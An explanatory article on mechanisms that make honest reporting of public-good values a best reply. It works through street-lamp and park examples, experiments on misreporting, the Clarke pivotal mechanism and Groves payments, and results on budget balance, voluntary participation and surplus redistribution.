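# Truth-revealing mechanisms for public goods: recent designs and how they hold up when people misreport

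## Why do people misstate what a public good is worth to them?

Economists usually call a good public if one person's use leaves just as much for others and nobody can shut out a person who has not paid. Hardly any real good meets both conditions perfectly, according to the lecture notes *Chapter 5*. Street lighting comes close. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007), a public guide to that year's economics prize, lists television programs and uncongested roads as examples.

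These two properties make it hard to find out what the good is worth. A person who buys a loaf of bread shows that it is worth at least its price to them. People can walk under street lighting without buying it, so someone has to ask what it is worth to them, and they can misstate the answer. The economist Paul Samuelson wrote in 1954 that with such goods "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals", as quoted in the essay *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017). He had in mind people who pretend to care less than they do, though under other payment arrangements people gain by pretending to care more. Since the 1970s economists have designed truth-revealing mechanisms, which are rules for deciding and paying that try to make honesty each person's best reply.

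### A lamp for three households

Three households on a private lane are thinking of buying a street lamp for $300. The lamp is worth $180 to Ana, $96 to Ben and $84 to Carl, and each knows only their own figure. Together they value it at $360, so buying it would leave them $60 better off in total.

| | Value | Payment if everyone is honest and pays in proportion to their report | Net value if everyone pays $100 |
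| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | $180 | $150 | +$80 |
| Ben | $96 | $80 | −$4 |
| Carl | $84 | $70 | −$16 |
| Total | $360 | $300 | +$60 |

Suppose first that each household reports a value, the lane buys the lamp if the reports total at least $300, and the households split the bill in proportion to their reports. If all three are honest, Ana pays $150 and comes out $30 ahead. If she reports $120 instead, the reports still total $300, so she pays $120 and comes out $60 ahead. Ben could also cut his report by $60 and keep the lamp, provided the other two stay honest. If two of them do it, the reports total only $240 and the lane doesn't buy the lamp. This is free riding, which means enjoying the good, or hoping to, while leaving the cost to others.

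If each household's bill is instead fixed in advance at $100, each cares about its net value, meaning its value minus its share of the cost. Ana's is +$80, and since no report can raise her bill, she may as well write $1,000. Ben and Carl would rather not have the lamp at this price, so they write zero. The household that exaggerates most can decide the outcome, even when the lamp is worth less than it costs. At $390, or $130 each, the lamp costs more than its total value to the three households. If Ben and Carl report truthfully, Ana can still get it bought by writing $210 instead of $180. She gains $50, while Ben loses $34 and Carl loses $46. If the town paid the whole bill, all three would have reason to overstate.

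The problem with the proportional rule arises because households don't know one another's values. If they did, reports of $120, $96 and $84 would be an equilibrium, meaning that no household could gain by changing its report alone, since any household that lowered its figure would lose the lamp. Silva (2020), in *Should the government provide public goods if it cannot commit?*, gives an example in which two people each value a project at 5 and it costs 8. Many divisions of the 8 are stable once both values are known. Silva calls the problem that remains when values are unknown "informational" free riding, and separates it from the "classical" kind, in which people ignore the benefit their own contribution brings to others. An exercise in *Chapter 5* shows classical free riding when nothing is secret. A dollar spent on yourself gives you 10 units of benefit, while a dollar spent on the shared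 good gives 5 units each to you and two neighbors. Spending on the shared good produces more total benefit, 15 units against 10, but a selfish person would still never do it. An authority that can collect payments can deal with classical free riding by taxing everybody, but it still has to learn people's values, which is the purpose of truth-revealing mechanisms.

### How much people really misreport

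Theory predicts whether people will overstate or understate what a public good is worth to them, but it takes experiments to measure by how much. In one of the best early experiments, the subjects didn't know they were taking part. For *Free Riding and Collective Action* (1981), Schneider and Pommerehne sent a woman posing as a publisher's representative into a class of 47 economics students in Zurich. She offered advance copies of a textbook by their own professor, which would be useful for their coming final exams. In the first round, students bid for copies, and the ten highest bidders across three universities would each pay their bid and get one, though the bids from the other two universities were invented. In the second, everyone would get a copy if the students together raised 4,200 Swiss francs. In the third, a foundation would cover any shortfall, so an offer of half a franc was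 enough.

The 42 students in the final analysis offered on average 27.62 francs, then 26.57, then 16.86. As the theory predicts, they cut their offers most when the foundation's promise made it safe to do so, yet they still offered 61 percent of their first bid when almost nothing would have been enough. That percentage probably overstates how honest they were, because people who will pay their own bid have a reason to bid low from the start. Ten students bid zero in the first round and positive sums later, and when Schneider and Pommerehne replaced the zeros with estimates, the share fell to 53 percent. They also warned that people who face the same choice repeatedly may learn to be more selfish.

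Bohm (1972), in *Estimating the demand for public goods*, asked groups of Stockholm residents what they would pay to watch a new television program, and varied what they would then owe: the full amount stated, a part of it, a flat fee, or nothing. Answers did not differ significantly between the groups that owed the full amount and those that owed the flat fee, and he concluded that the risk of misrepresentation "may have been exaggerated". But his instructions also told people who owed the flat fee that giving their true figure was something of a duty, and it is hard to say how much of their honesty came from that.

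Evidence that people overstate what a public good is worth to them comes from surveys in which they doubt they will ever have to pay. Brent, Gangadharan and colleagues, in *Reducing bias in preference elicitation for environmental public goods*, interviewed 981 people in Melbourne and Sydney about local water projects. They gave a random part of the sample money during the interview and told them that one of their ten choices would be binding. At the end, each respondent would draw a number from 1 to 10 to pick the choice, and its price would be taken from their money and given to a nearby water project. This made no statistically significant difference across the whole sample, but it did among low-income respondents. Brent and colleagues calculate that doubt about payment had inflated that group's stated values by a factor of at least 1.72. An effect in one subgroup is weaker evidence than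 an effect across the whole sample, though this one is in the expected direction.

Many people are more honest than a purely selfish calculation would make them, but nobody knows in advance who they are. When Throsby and Withers (1986), in *Strategic bias and demand for public goods*, surveyed attitudes to public support for the arts, they found significant free riding that was unrelated to the social characteristics they could observe. A planner could not correct for it by, say, marking up the answers of the young or the rich. Schneider and Pommerehne note that as a group grows, concealing one's preferences becomes less attractive for private goods and more attractive for public ones.

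### What a designer wants

A mechanism is a rule that turns people's reports or bids into a decision and a set of payments. The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the idea in 1960 as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed beforehand assigns an outcome to each possible set of messages. Both of the lane's payment rules are bad mechanisms.

Judging a mechanism requires a measure of how well off it leaves people. Nearly all of this literature assumes quasilinear preferences, meaning that a person's benefit is their value for the good, if the group provides it, minus whatever they pay. Silva writes this as *u* = *vg* − *t*, where *v* is the person's private value, *g* is 1 if the group provides the good and 0 if not, and *t* is the payment. Under this assumption, a dollar matters equally to a person whether or not the group provides the good, and however much they have already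 paid. Payments can then influence people's reports without changing which decision is best for the group, and it makes sense to add one person's dollars to another's.

The assumption is convenient but not quite true. In the first round in Zurich, the students' bids rose by about 3 francs for every 100 francs of income. The money value people place on a good reflects what they can afford as well as what they care about, so a rule that maximizes total money value gives more weight to the wishes of the rich. This hardly matters for a lamp, but it might for a hospital.

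When preferences are quasilinear, the designer usually has four goals. The decision should be efficient, so the group picks the option with the largest total value after costs. Reports should be truthful. The budget should balance, with payments adding up exactly to the cost. Participation should be voluntary, so nobody ends up worse off than if they had stayed out. Silva uses a stricter version of the participation condition, under which no one may lose even after all the reports are in.

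Each goal is easy to reach if one gives up the others. Suppose the lane's residents decide on the $300 lamp by majority vote, with each paying $100 if it passes. No voter can gain by voting against their own net value, and the payments cover the bill. But Ben and Carl vote no, so the residents turn down a lamp that would have left them $60 better off in total, because the vote gives Ana's +$80 and Ben's −$4 equal weight. The pivotal mechanism, which charges a person only if their report changed the decision, is the classical way to account for the size of net values and still get honest answers.

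### Two strengths of truthfulness

The majority vote is strategy-proof, meaning that no one can gain by misreporting alone, whatever the others report. Bayesian truthfulness is a weaker standard, under which honesty is best on average if the others are honest and people's beliefs about one another's values are correct.

Two neighbors, Dora and Emil, are deciding whether to buy a shared gate that costs $100. Each is equally likely to value it at $80 or $40, and both know these odds. They buy the gate unless both report $40. If both report $80, they pay $50 each. If the reports differ, the person who reported $80 pays $60 and the other pays $40.

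Suppose the gate is worth $80 to Dora. If Emil reports $40, she gains $20 by being honest and nothing by reporting $40, since they then do not buy it. If Emil reports $80, she gains $30 by being honest and $40 by reporting $40. If Emil is equally likely to report either amount, she gains $25 on average by being honest and $20 by lying. A neighbor whose value really is $40 breaks even by being honest and always loses by reporting $80. The rule is therefore Bayesian truthful. It is not strategy-proof, because Dora would lie if she learned that Emil was going to report $80. Even without knowing his report, she gains more on average by lying if she thinks the chance that he will report $80 is above two in three.

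By accepting the weaker standard, the neighbors get a rule that decides efficiently, balances the budget and never leaves an honest person worse off. The rule can do all this partly because only two values are possible. When values can fall anywhere in a range, these goals conflict more easily. According to the Nobel Prize text, no mechanism with voluntary participation can carry out every worthwhile trade between a buyer and a seller whose ranges overlap.

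### The revelation principle and its limits

A designer can reproduce the equilibrium outcome of any mechanism with one that simply asks people what the good is worth to them and gives them no reason to lie. The designer works out what each person would have done in the original mechanism given their value, and has the new mechanism do it for them. This result, called the revelation principle, is mainly useful for narrowing the search, because if no such truthful mechanism achieves a goal, no mechanism does.

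Under the principle, honesty is a best reply, but people may not notice that it is. The truthful version also may not be simple, fast or even computable, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out for trading systems. There can be other equilibria too. In the vote above, suppose the lamp is worth $150 to each of the three households, so that each gains $50 by having it. If each expects the other two to vote no, its own vote cannot change the result, so all three may vote no even though they all want the lamp. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (2026) proves that a suitable change in the payments makes truth the only equilibrium when people's private values are independent and can take only finitely many levels.

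Silva points to another assumption, that the designer will stick to the rule after reading the reports. A committee that learns what the lamp is worth to Ana may be tempted to send her a bigger bill, and if she expects that, she will not tell them. For projects that are either provided or not, he finds that if nobody is to lose, a well-meaning ruler who cannot make binding promises can achieve only what people could achieve themselves by talking first and then contributing voluntarily.

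### Five ways a truthful rule can fail

The first is a lie by one person. A strategy-proof rule removes the incentive for this by definition, but a Bayesian truthful rule removes it only while people's beliefs are right. Dora's two-in-three threshold shows how a change in beliefs can bring the incentive back.

Strategy-proofness only prevents people from gaining by lying alone, so they may still gain by lying together. In the vote over the $300 lamp, Ana can offer Ben $10 to vote yes. Ben loses $4 on the lamp but comes out $6 ahead, Ana still gains $70, and Carl pays $100 for something worth $84 to him. This deal happens to produce the efficient decision, but other deals will not.

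One person may pose as several, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. If Ana registers two invented households, she controls three of the five votes. If the bill still goes only to the three real households, she gets her lamp for $100.

People may also refuse to join. Carl will opt out of an equal split if he can, because his share is more than the lamp is worth to him. The other two would then owe $150 each, so Ben leaves as well, and Ana is left with a $300 bill for a lamp worth $180 to her.

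Finally, people may misunderstand the rule. Ben might vote yes because the lamp is worth $96 to him, forgetting that he was asked whether it is worth $100. He gains nothing by this mistake, and a proof that honest answers are in his interest doesn't prevent it.

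## How does the pivotal mechanism make honesty the best report?

The pivotal mechanism adds up people's reported net values, unlike a majority vote, which doesn't take their size into account. It also charges anyone whose report changes the result, because simply adding up the reports would reward whoever exaggerates most.

### The rule

1. Before anyone reports, the group divides the cost of the project into fixed shares.
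2. Each person reports a net value, which may be negative.
3. The group adds up the reports and builds if the total is more than zero.
4. The group then repeats the sum without each person in turn. If the decision would have been the same, that person pays no tax. If it would have been different, the person is pivotal and pays a tax equal to the net loss that the change caused the others, going by the others' own reports.

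Apt (2011), in *A Primer on Strategic Games*, applies the rule to a project that costs 30. A, B and C would each pay 10 and value the project at 6, 7 and 25 respectively. In the table, final utility means a person's net value from the decision minus any tax.

| | Value | Net value | Total of the others' net values | Decision without this person | Tax | Final utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
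| A | 6 | −4 | 12 | Build | 0 | −4 |
| B | 7 | −3 | 11 | Build | 0 | −3 |
| C | 25 | +15 | −7 | Don't build | 7 | 8 |

The net values add up to 8, so the group builds. A and B alone would not have built. C's report leaves A worse off by 4 and B by 3, so C pays 7.

The reports of A and B set a price for C, who can have the project for a tax of 7 or go without it for nothing. The project is worth 15 to C, so getting it at that price leaves C with a gain of 8. Any report above 7 gets C the project for the same tax, while a report below 7 leaves C with 0. C doesn't know the price when reporting, but an honest 15 leads to the right choice at any price. If the others' losses had come to 20, C could have won only by exaggerating, and would have paid 20 for something worth 15. Honesty is best only because C's own report doesn't set the size of the tax. If C had to pay whatever C reported, 8 would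 be a better report than 15.

A could stop the project by reporting a value below −12, which would mean claiming that the project would harm A even if it were free. A would then pay a tax of 12 to avoid a loss of 4. Any report above −12 leaves A with the same outcome, so honesty is one of many best reports for A.

The same logic works in an auction. If three bidders value a painting at 18, 21 and 24, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, the winner pays 21 and nobody gains by bidding below their true value. The economist William Vickrey proposed that auction in 1961, and Green, Kohlberg and Laffont (1976), in *Partial Equilibrium Approach to the Free-Rider Problem*, describe the pivotal mechanism as its counterpart for public goods. On the lane, the mechanism would remove Ana's reason to overstate. Exaggerating gained her $50 when the lamp cost $390, but she would now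 pay a tax of $80, the sum of Ben's and Carl's losses, and end up $30 worse off than if she had reported honestly.

Edward Clarke worked out the rule in his doctoral thesis at the University of Chicago. According to an obituary from the Cato Institute, his adviser George Stigler did not believe that he had solved the problem and refused him the degree. A memorial notice in Princeton Alumni Weekly, *Edward H. Clarke ’62*, lists Paul Samuelson, who had written about "false signals" in 1954, among those who thought the problem had no solution. Clarke published the rule in 1971 and spent most of his career as a government economist in Washington. Chicago gave him the degree in 1978. In 1973, Theodore Groves published a family of payment rules that also make honesty the best report, and Clarke's rule belongs to that family. Economists call Clarke's rule the Clarke tax or the pivotal mechanism,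 and often refer to it as VCG, after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves.

### Why no lie helps

Groves's payments work for any number of options, such as no lamp, a small lamp and a large lamp. Everyone reports a net value for each option, and the group picks the option *d* with the largest total. Take one person and let *S*(*d*) be the total of everybody else's reported net values from that option. The person pays

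*t* = *h* − *S*(*d*),

where *h* is any amount that depends only on what the others reported. A negative *t* means that the person receives money.

If *v*(*d*) is the person's true net value, their final utility is *v*(*d*) − *t*, which equals *v*(*d*) + *S*(*d*) − *h*. Their report can't change *h*, so they want the option that makes *v*(*d*) + *S*(*d*) as large as possible. If they report *v* honestly, the group picks that option, because it has the largest total. A lie either leaves both the decision and the payment unchanged or moves the group to an option where *v*(*d*) + *S*(*d*) is no larger. The argument doesn't assume that the others are honest, so the rule is strategy-proof.

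The simplest choice is *h* = 0. With values of 6, 7 and 25, A would then receive 12, B would receive 11 and C would pay 7. All three would end up with a final utility of 8, the net value of the project to the whole group. Each person does best when the group does best, so nobody gains by lying.

The drawback is that someone outside the group would have to pay 16 in subsidies for a project whose net value is 8. As Green and colleagues point out, with *h* = 0 the subsidies always equal the project's net value times one less than the number of people. Subtracting a large constant from everyone's payment would cover this, but people would then owe heavy taxes whenever the group turned a project down. The proof also covers only one person misreporting at a time. Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, note that under this version two people can both gain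 a lot by reporting enormous values.

The pivotal mechanism sets *h* to the best total the others could reach without the person. For C, *h* is 0, since A and B would not build. Their total from building is −7, so C pays 0 − (−7) = 7. For A, *h* is 12, and the others' total from building is also 12, so A pays nothing. The tax is never negative, because the group's decision can never give the others more than their own best choice would. The mechanism therefore never needs outside money.

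### What happens when the group says no

Now let the values be 4, 3 and 22, with the cost still 30.

| | Value | Net value | Total of the others' net values | Decision without this person | Tax | Final utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | −6 | 5 | Build | 5 | −5 |
| B | 3 | −7 | 6 | Build | 6 | −6 |
| C | 22 | +12 | −13 | Don't build | 0 | 0 |

The total is −1, so the group does not build. A and B are both pivotal, because the project would have gone ahead if either had been absent. Reporting honestly is still best for both, since A pays 5 to avoid losing 6 and B pays 6 to avoid losing 7. But together they pay 11, and nobody receives anything.

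The 11 in taxes is a real loss to the group. If the three had built the project without any taxes, they would have lost 1 in total. The mechanism led to the efficient decision, which saved them that 1, but it took 11 from them in taxes. With values of 6, 7 and 25, it took 7 of the 8 that the project was worth. Green and colleagues show that the taxes can never exceed half the sum of the reported net values, ignoring minus signs. For net values of −6, −7 and +12 that limit is 12.5, so 11 is close to the maximum.

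Whether anyone loses by taking part depends on what would happen if they stayed out. Green and colleagues assume that the others would still decide and that the decision would bind everyone. Under that assumption, nobody prefers to stay out. In the project that goes ahead, A loses 4 with or without reporting. In the project that fails, A loses 5 by reporting and would lose 6 by staying out. But if staying out means no project and no charge, A and B lose by taking part in both cases and would refuse to join.

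Much of the damage comes from cost shares that don't match people's values. For the project worth 6, 7 and 25, shares of 5, 5 and 20 would make the net values +1, +2 and +5. Nobody would be pivotal, so nobody would pay a tax, and everyone would gain. But the group has to set the shares before it sees the reports. If the shares depended on the reports, people would understate their values, as Ana did under the proportional split.

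### Why the payments have to take this form

For a single project, a short argument shows that there is little scope for a payment rule that keeps people honest without the pivotal mechanism's waste.

Suppose the others' reports are fixed and their net values add up to *S*. If a person could pay less by sending a different report that led to the same decision, they would send it. A strategy-proof rule can therefore have only two payments for this person, one if the group builds and one if it doesn't. An efficient rule switches from not building to building when the person's net value passes −*S*. A person at that point must be indifferent between the two outcomes, since otherwise somebody just to one side of it would gain by lying. Building is worth −*S* to that person, so the payment must be −*S* higher when the group builds than when it doesn't. If *h* is the payment when the group doesn't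 build, the payment when it does is *h* − *S*, which is Groves's formula.

In *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, Laffont and Green (1977) proved that any rule that always makes truth a dominant strategy and always picks the efficient option must use Groves payments, so the designer can choose only *h*. Hashimoto and Shiozawa (2016), in *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Mechanisms for Public Decision with Money*, cite a 1986 result by Hervé Moulin that the pivotal mechanism is the only one of these rules that also meets a certain lower bound on people's welfare.

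The argument works only if people's values can lie just on either side of the switching point. Suppose everyone knows that C's net value is either +2 or +15, while A and B still report −4 and −3. The group should build only if C's value is +15. Because C's value can't fall between the two, any tax between 2 and 15 keeps C honest, so the designer doesn't have to charge the Groves payment of 7.

Holmstrom (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, showed that Groves payments remain the only possibility if the set of possible values is smoothly connected, which roughly means that one can move gradually between any two possible sets of values without passing through an impossible one. He also gave an example of a disconnected set where other payments work. Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, used calculus to derive a narrower version,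 for goods that come in any amount and people whose tastes differ by a single number. In their derivation, *h* is the constant of integration. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) generalizes Groves payments to disconnected sets of values and shows that the standard efficient mechanism does not raise as much revenue there as it could.

Gaps between possible values are little help for most public goods. Someone could value a street lamp at $84, $85 or anything in between, and a planner would need a good reason to rule out a whole range of values.

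### Why the money cannot stay in the group

Returning the taxes to the group would avoid the waste, but it gives people a reason to lie. In the project with values of 6, 7 and 25, suppose the group returns C's tax of 7 in three equal parts, so that A gets back 2⅓. If A reports a value of 0 instead of 6, the reported net values total 2, so the group still builds. C's tax rises to 13 because A's reported loss has grown, and A's refund rises to 4⅓, a gain of 2 from lying. Green and colleagues find that this temptation fades in large populations, but it never fully disappears in a small group.

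A cleverer choice of *h* cannot solve the problem either. Suppose Dora and Emil each pay $50 for their $100 gate, and their values can fall anywhere in a range that includes $80 and $40, so their net values can be +$30 or −$10. For the budget to balance, whatever one of them pays on top of the $50 must go to the other. By Groves's formula, their *h* terms must then add up to the total net value if they buy the gate and to zero if they don't.

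| Dora's net value | Emil's net value | Decision | The two *h* terms must add up to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +$30 | +$30 | Buy | $60 |
| +$30 | −$10 | Buy | $20 |
| −$10 | +$30 | Buy | $20 |
| −$10 | −$10 | Don't buy | $0 |

Dora's *h* depends only on Emil's report, and Emil's only on Dora's, so the table has only four *h* terms. Each term appears once in the top and bottom rows combined, where the four must total $60. Each also appears once in the two middle rows combined, where they must total $40, so no set of values can satisfy every row.

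The rule that Dora and Emil used earlier balanced its budget and decided efficiently, but it was only Bayesian truthful. No strategy-proof rule can do both when values can vary freely. Hashimoto and Shiozawa add that this remains impossible even if the group may decide by lottery.

Accepting a surplus doesn't remove the conflict with voluntary participation. Suppose nobody may end up worse off than with no project and no charge. Then nobody can owe anything when the group rejects a project. The payment in that case is *h*, so no *h* can be above zero. This covers every *h*, because a low enough report from one person would stop the project however much the others want it. When the group does build, the payments add up to the sum of the *h* terms minus a multiple of the project's net value. That total is below zero, so someone outside the group has to pay. A and B's tax for an unbuilt project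 is therefore not peculiar to Clarke's version. Apt notes that, for this kind of project, every truthful rule that decides efficiently and needs no outside money has the same defect.

The budget can sometimes balance exactly when the good comes in any amount, such as the opening hours of a park. Suppose each person's net value for *K* units is *θK* − *K*²/2, where *θ* is a private number, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before by the same amount for everybody. The largest possible total for *n* people is then the square of the sum of their *θ*s, divided by 2*n*. Expanded, this is a sum of terms that each involve at most two people. With three or more people, the designer can put every term into the *h* of somebody it doesn't involve, and the budget balances exactly. With two people, this fails because one term involves both of them. Laffont and Maskin show that balance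 is impossible for two people in nearly any smooth setting, and that it also fails for three or more with several other common value formulas. They conjecture that the quadratic case is the only interesting one where it works.

Outside information about the size of the surplus also helps. The surplus is the largest total net value the group can reach, and it is zero if the best choice is to do nothing. *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities* (Nakamura, 2026) shows that, for three people, voluntary participation without a deficit becomes possible if the planner knows that the surplus is either zero or between two-thirds of some figure and that figure. Suppose the planner knows that the surplus is either zero or between 6 and 9. With values of 6, 7 and 25, the surplus is 8, and the rule gives everyone a final utility of 8 − 6 = 2. C pays 13, A receives 6 and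 B receives 5, which leaves 2 over. To balance the budget exactly, the planner would have to know that the surplus is either zero or 8.

For two people the range is wider, from half the figure to the whole of it, and Nakamura suggests using the mechanism for a boundary dispute between two landowners. A mediator who had seen many such disputes might be able to guess the gains from a settlement to within a factor of two. A planner would probably struggle to guess closely enough for a park and a few hundred households, because the range narrows as the group grows. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (2016) confirms that the impossibility holds for public goods when people can value the options in any way, but finds that it is not very restrictive when there are many participants.

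## Can a strategy-proof mechanism pay for the good?

The pivotal mechanism covers the cost of a project because everyone has to pay a share, including people like Carl, who lose from the project. If people can refuse to join, the group can't charge anyone more than they expect to gain, and large groups then struggle to raise the money.

### Why large groups raise so little

Suppose each resident of a town values a park at either $10 or nothing, with equal probability. Residents know their own values when they decide whether to join. The town builds the park if a majority report $10. A resident who wants the park could report zero, and would lose it only if that one report decided the result. In a town of 101 people, the chance of this is about 8 percent. Reporting honestly is therefore worth about 80 cents to that resident, and the town can't charge more than that on average. It can't charge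 anything to people who don't want the park, so it raises about $40 on average. In a town of 10,001, the chance falls to 0.8 percent, each person who wants the park pays about 8 cents on average, and the town raises about $400.

At $4 per resident, the park costs $404 in the smaller town and $40,004 in the larger one. No decision rule would raise more than majority rule here, so if the payments have to cover the cost on average, the smaller town can build the park at most about 10 percent of the time, and the larger one about 1 percent. Yet the park is worth its cost about 98 percent of the time in the smaller town and practically always in the larger one.

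George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that if people may stay out, the chance of providing a public good falls to zero as the group grows. Their result covers goods that are open to everyone, with independent private values and a cost that grows in proportion to the group. Norman (2002) explains why in *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*. People see that they have little influence on the decision, so those with high values won't pay much more than those with the lowest.

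Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, finds a similar problem without assuming that the provider knows how likely each value is. The provider seeks profit and is cautious, comparing rules by their worst outcome, then by their second worst, and so on. In a large group, it provides the good with appreciable probability only when nearly everyone has a high value. Under an efficient rule, no single person can change the decision when many have high values, so the provider can charge them no more than it charges people with low values. To charge them more, it has to provide the good less often when fewer people have high values. An auctioneer who is cautious in the same way chooses an efficient auction.

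### Balancing the budget exactly

A group could insist that payments match the cost every time and that nobody ever loses. Kuzmics and Steg (2016), in *On public good provision mechanisms with dominant strategies and balanced budget*, point out that if a rule balances the budget only on average, somebody has to cover the deficits, and they doubt that anyone sells insurance against them.

These demands leave very few strategy-proof rules. As in the pivotal mechanism, the others' reports set each person's price. Here, that price is the lowest report the person could make and still get the good built. People pay their price if the group builds and nothing if it doesn't, assuming that a person with the lowest possible value never gains from the rule. Whenever the group builds, the prices must add up to the cost.

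If Ana's value rises when the group was already going to build, her own price stays the same. Ben's and Carl's prices can't rise, because a higher report from Ana never makes the group less willing to build. They can't fall either, because the total would no longer cover the cost. So the group has to fix all the prices in advance, and it builds only if everyone's value is at least as high as their price. Kuzmics and Steg call this a threshold mechanism. Some other rules meet the same demands by letting a person with the lowest possible value gain, but the rule with the greatest expected welfare always has the threshold form.

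Threshold rules give every person a veto, and the share of the possible gain that is lost grows quickly with the group. Suppose Dora and Emil each value their $100 gate at between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely. The best threshold rule asks $50 from each. They buy the gate only a quarter of the time, although it is worth its cost half the time, and they capture three-quarters of the possible gain. With three neighbors and a $150 gate, they buy it one time in eight and capture less than half of the gain. The town of 101 would almost never get its park, because nobody will pay more than $10 toward the $404, so at least 41 residents must be charged. The chance that all 41 want the park is about one in two trillion.

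### Goods whose cost grows slowly

The Mailath–Postlewaite result depends on the cost growing in proportion to the size of the group. Some costs don't grow this way. A recording of a song, for example, costs the same to make however many people listen to it. Xi and Xie show in *Strength in numbers* that a large group can cover a cost that grows more slowly than the square root of the number of people, but not one that grows faster.

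In the park example, the number of residents who want the park varies randomly around half the town, typically by an amount that grows with the square root of the population. The chance that the others split evenly enough for one report to decide the result therefore shrinks in proportion to one over that square root. Multiplying this chance by the number of people gives a total that grows with the square root of the population, so a town with four times as many people can raise only twice as much money.

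Xi and Xie's rule, which they call adjusted mean-thresholding, works like this:

1. The planner estimates the average value of the good to one person and multiplies it by the number of people.
2. The planner subtracts a margin from this expected total.
3. The group builds if the reports add up to at least the result.
4. If the group builds, each person pays the lowest report that would still have led to building, given the others' reports. Most people usually pay nothing.

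The margin has to be large enough that the group nearly always builds, but a larger margin raises less money because each report is less likely to change the decision. In the town of 10,001, majority rule raises about $400 on average but builds only half the time. If 4,900 reports of $10 are enough, the town builds 98 percent of the time but raises about $52. Xi and Xie let the margin grow slightly faster than the square root of the population. The chance of building then approaches certainty, and the payments eventually cover any cost that grows more slowly than the square root. If the cost grows faster than that, the chance of building goes to zero under every rule that gives people reason to be honest, lets them stay out, and covers its costs on average.

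The rule needs much less information than the best possible one, since the planner has to know only the average value, not how values are spread around it. But it covers the cost only on average, and people pay only when the total of their reports is very close to the cutoff. In the park example, the $52 average comes from roughly one decision in a thousand, in which 4,900 people pay $10 each. In all the others, the town has to pay the whole bill from other funds. Xi and Xie also assume that people's values are independent, so the rule doesn't account for a recession that lowers everyone's value at once.

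### Using the power to tax

Fryxell's *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem* proposes a version of the pivotal mechanism for large populations whose government can make people pay whether or not they want the good. Under this cost-sharing pivotal mechanism, nobody pays if nothing is produced, whereas the Clarke tax charged A and B a total of 11 for a project that the group didn't build. Fryxell's mechanism is strategy-proof and efficient, and its budget comes closer to balancing as the population grows.

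If the good harms nobody, these properties largely determine the payments. If the others' values don't cover the cost, you can stop the project by reporting a low enough value, and you then pay nothing. Groves's formula therefore requires you to pay the cost minus the others' total value if the group builds. If the others' values do cover the cost, the group builds regardless of your report, and the government can charge you any amount that doesn't depend on it, such as an equal share of the cost. For a project that costs 30, this gives the following payments.

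| Values of A, B and C | Decision | Payments of A, B and C | Payments minus cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6, 7 and 25 | Build | 10, 10 and 17 | +7 |
| 4, 3 and 22 | Don't build | 0, 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 4, 3 and 24 | Build | 3, 2 and 23 | −2 |

In a large population, the total value is rarely close enough to the cost for one person's report to change the decision, so usually everyone pays an equal share and the budget balances exactly. When the two are close, though, the shortfall can be large. If 100 people each value a project at 10 and it costs 995, each of them pays 5, and the government has to cover the other 495.

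Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, studies when the budget imbalance disappears. He assumes that people's values depend partly on a shared shock that nobody observes, so the planner has to learn about it from their reports. If values were independent, a planner in a large country could predict the average and would hardly need to ask. Hellwig proves that efficiency still conflicts with exact budget balance if honesty must be best whatever people believe about the shock. But in the Clarke–Groves mechanisms, which never run a deficit, the chance of a surplus above any given size goes to zero as the population grows. Earlier work had shown only that the expected surplus per person goes to zero.

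Hellwig doesn't require that people be willing to join. Under equal shares, about half the town would pay $4 each for a park that is worth nothing to them.

### Handing back the surplus

The surplus may not disappear in small groups, so researchers have looked for ways to return it. Splitting C's tax equally gave A a reason to lie, but a refund avoids this problem if each person's share depends only on what the others report.

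Guo (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision*, describes a rule that Cavallo proposed in 2006. It works with any version of VCG. For each person, the planner calculates the smallest total tax possible given the others' reports and pays that person an equal share of it. The rule returns nearly all the money in a large auction for a single item, but nothing for a yes-or-no project with equal cost shares. In such a project, any one person could report a value high or low enough that nobody would be pivotal, so the smallest possible total is always zero.

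Better rules for public projects charge people more in some cases to return more in others. Researchers compare these rules by the share of the best possible total that the group keeps in the worst case. When the group doesn't build, the total includes the money it saves. For example, if a project costs 30 and people value it at 4, 3 and 22, the group doesn't build and could keep 30, but it loses 11 in taxes, so it keeps 63 percent. This measure is generous because it counts money the group never had to spend.

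The best rule for three people guarantees two-thirds. In 2012, Naroditskiy and colleagues conjectured that the best guarantee approaches 100 percent as the group grows. One rule guaranteed about 10 percent in large groups, and Guo later found one that guarantees just over half. The 2026 paper proves that the guarantee can approach 100 percent for values of any kind, without ever running a deficit.

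Guo starts from the shortfall, the amount by which the reports fall short of the cost. Using the shortfall in everyone's payment would balance the budget exactly, but it depends on each person's own report, which must not affect their refund. The planner therefore estimates it for each person by replacing that person's report with other people's reports and averaging the results. The planner then estimates the error in the same way, corrects for it, and repeats the process on the error that remains. After *m* rounds, the remaining error is at most 1/*H*ₘ times the average report, where *H*ₘ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*. A small extra charge on everyone then rules out a deficit.

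The sum *H*ₘ grows without limit, but very slowly. For a million people, Guo's formula gives about ten rounds, which leaves an error of up to a third of the average report. The extra charge can double the resulting loss, so the proven guarantee for a million people is weaker than that of Guo's earlier rule. The new result answers a question about the limit but doesn't yet give a town a better refund rule. Guo also allows payments that leave some people worse off than if they had stayed out.

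### Keeping out people who don't pay

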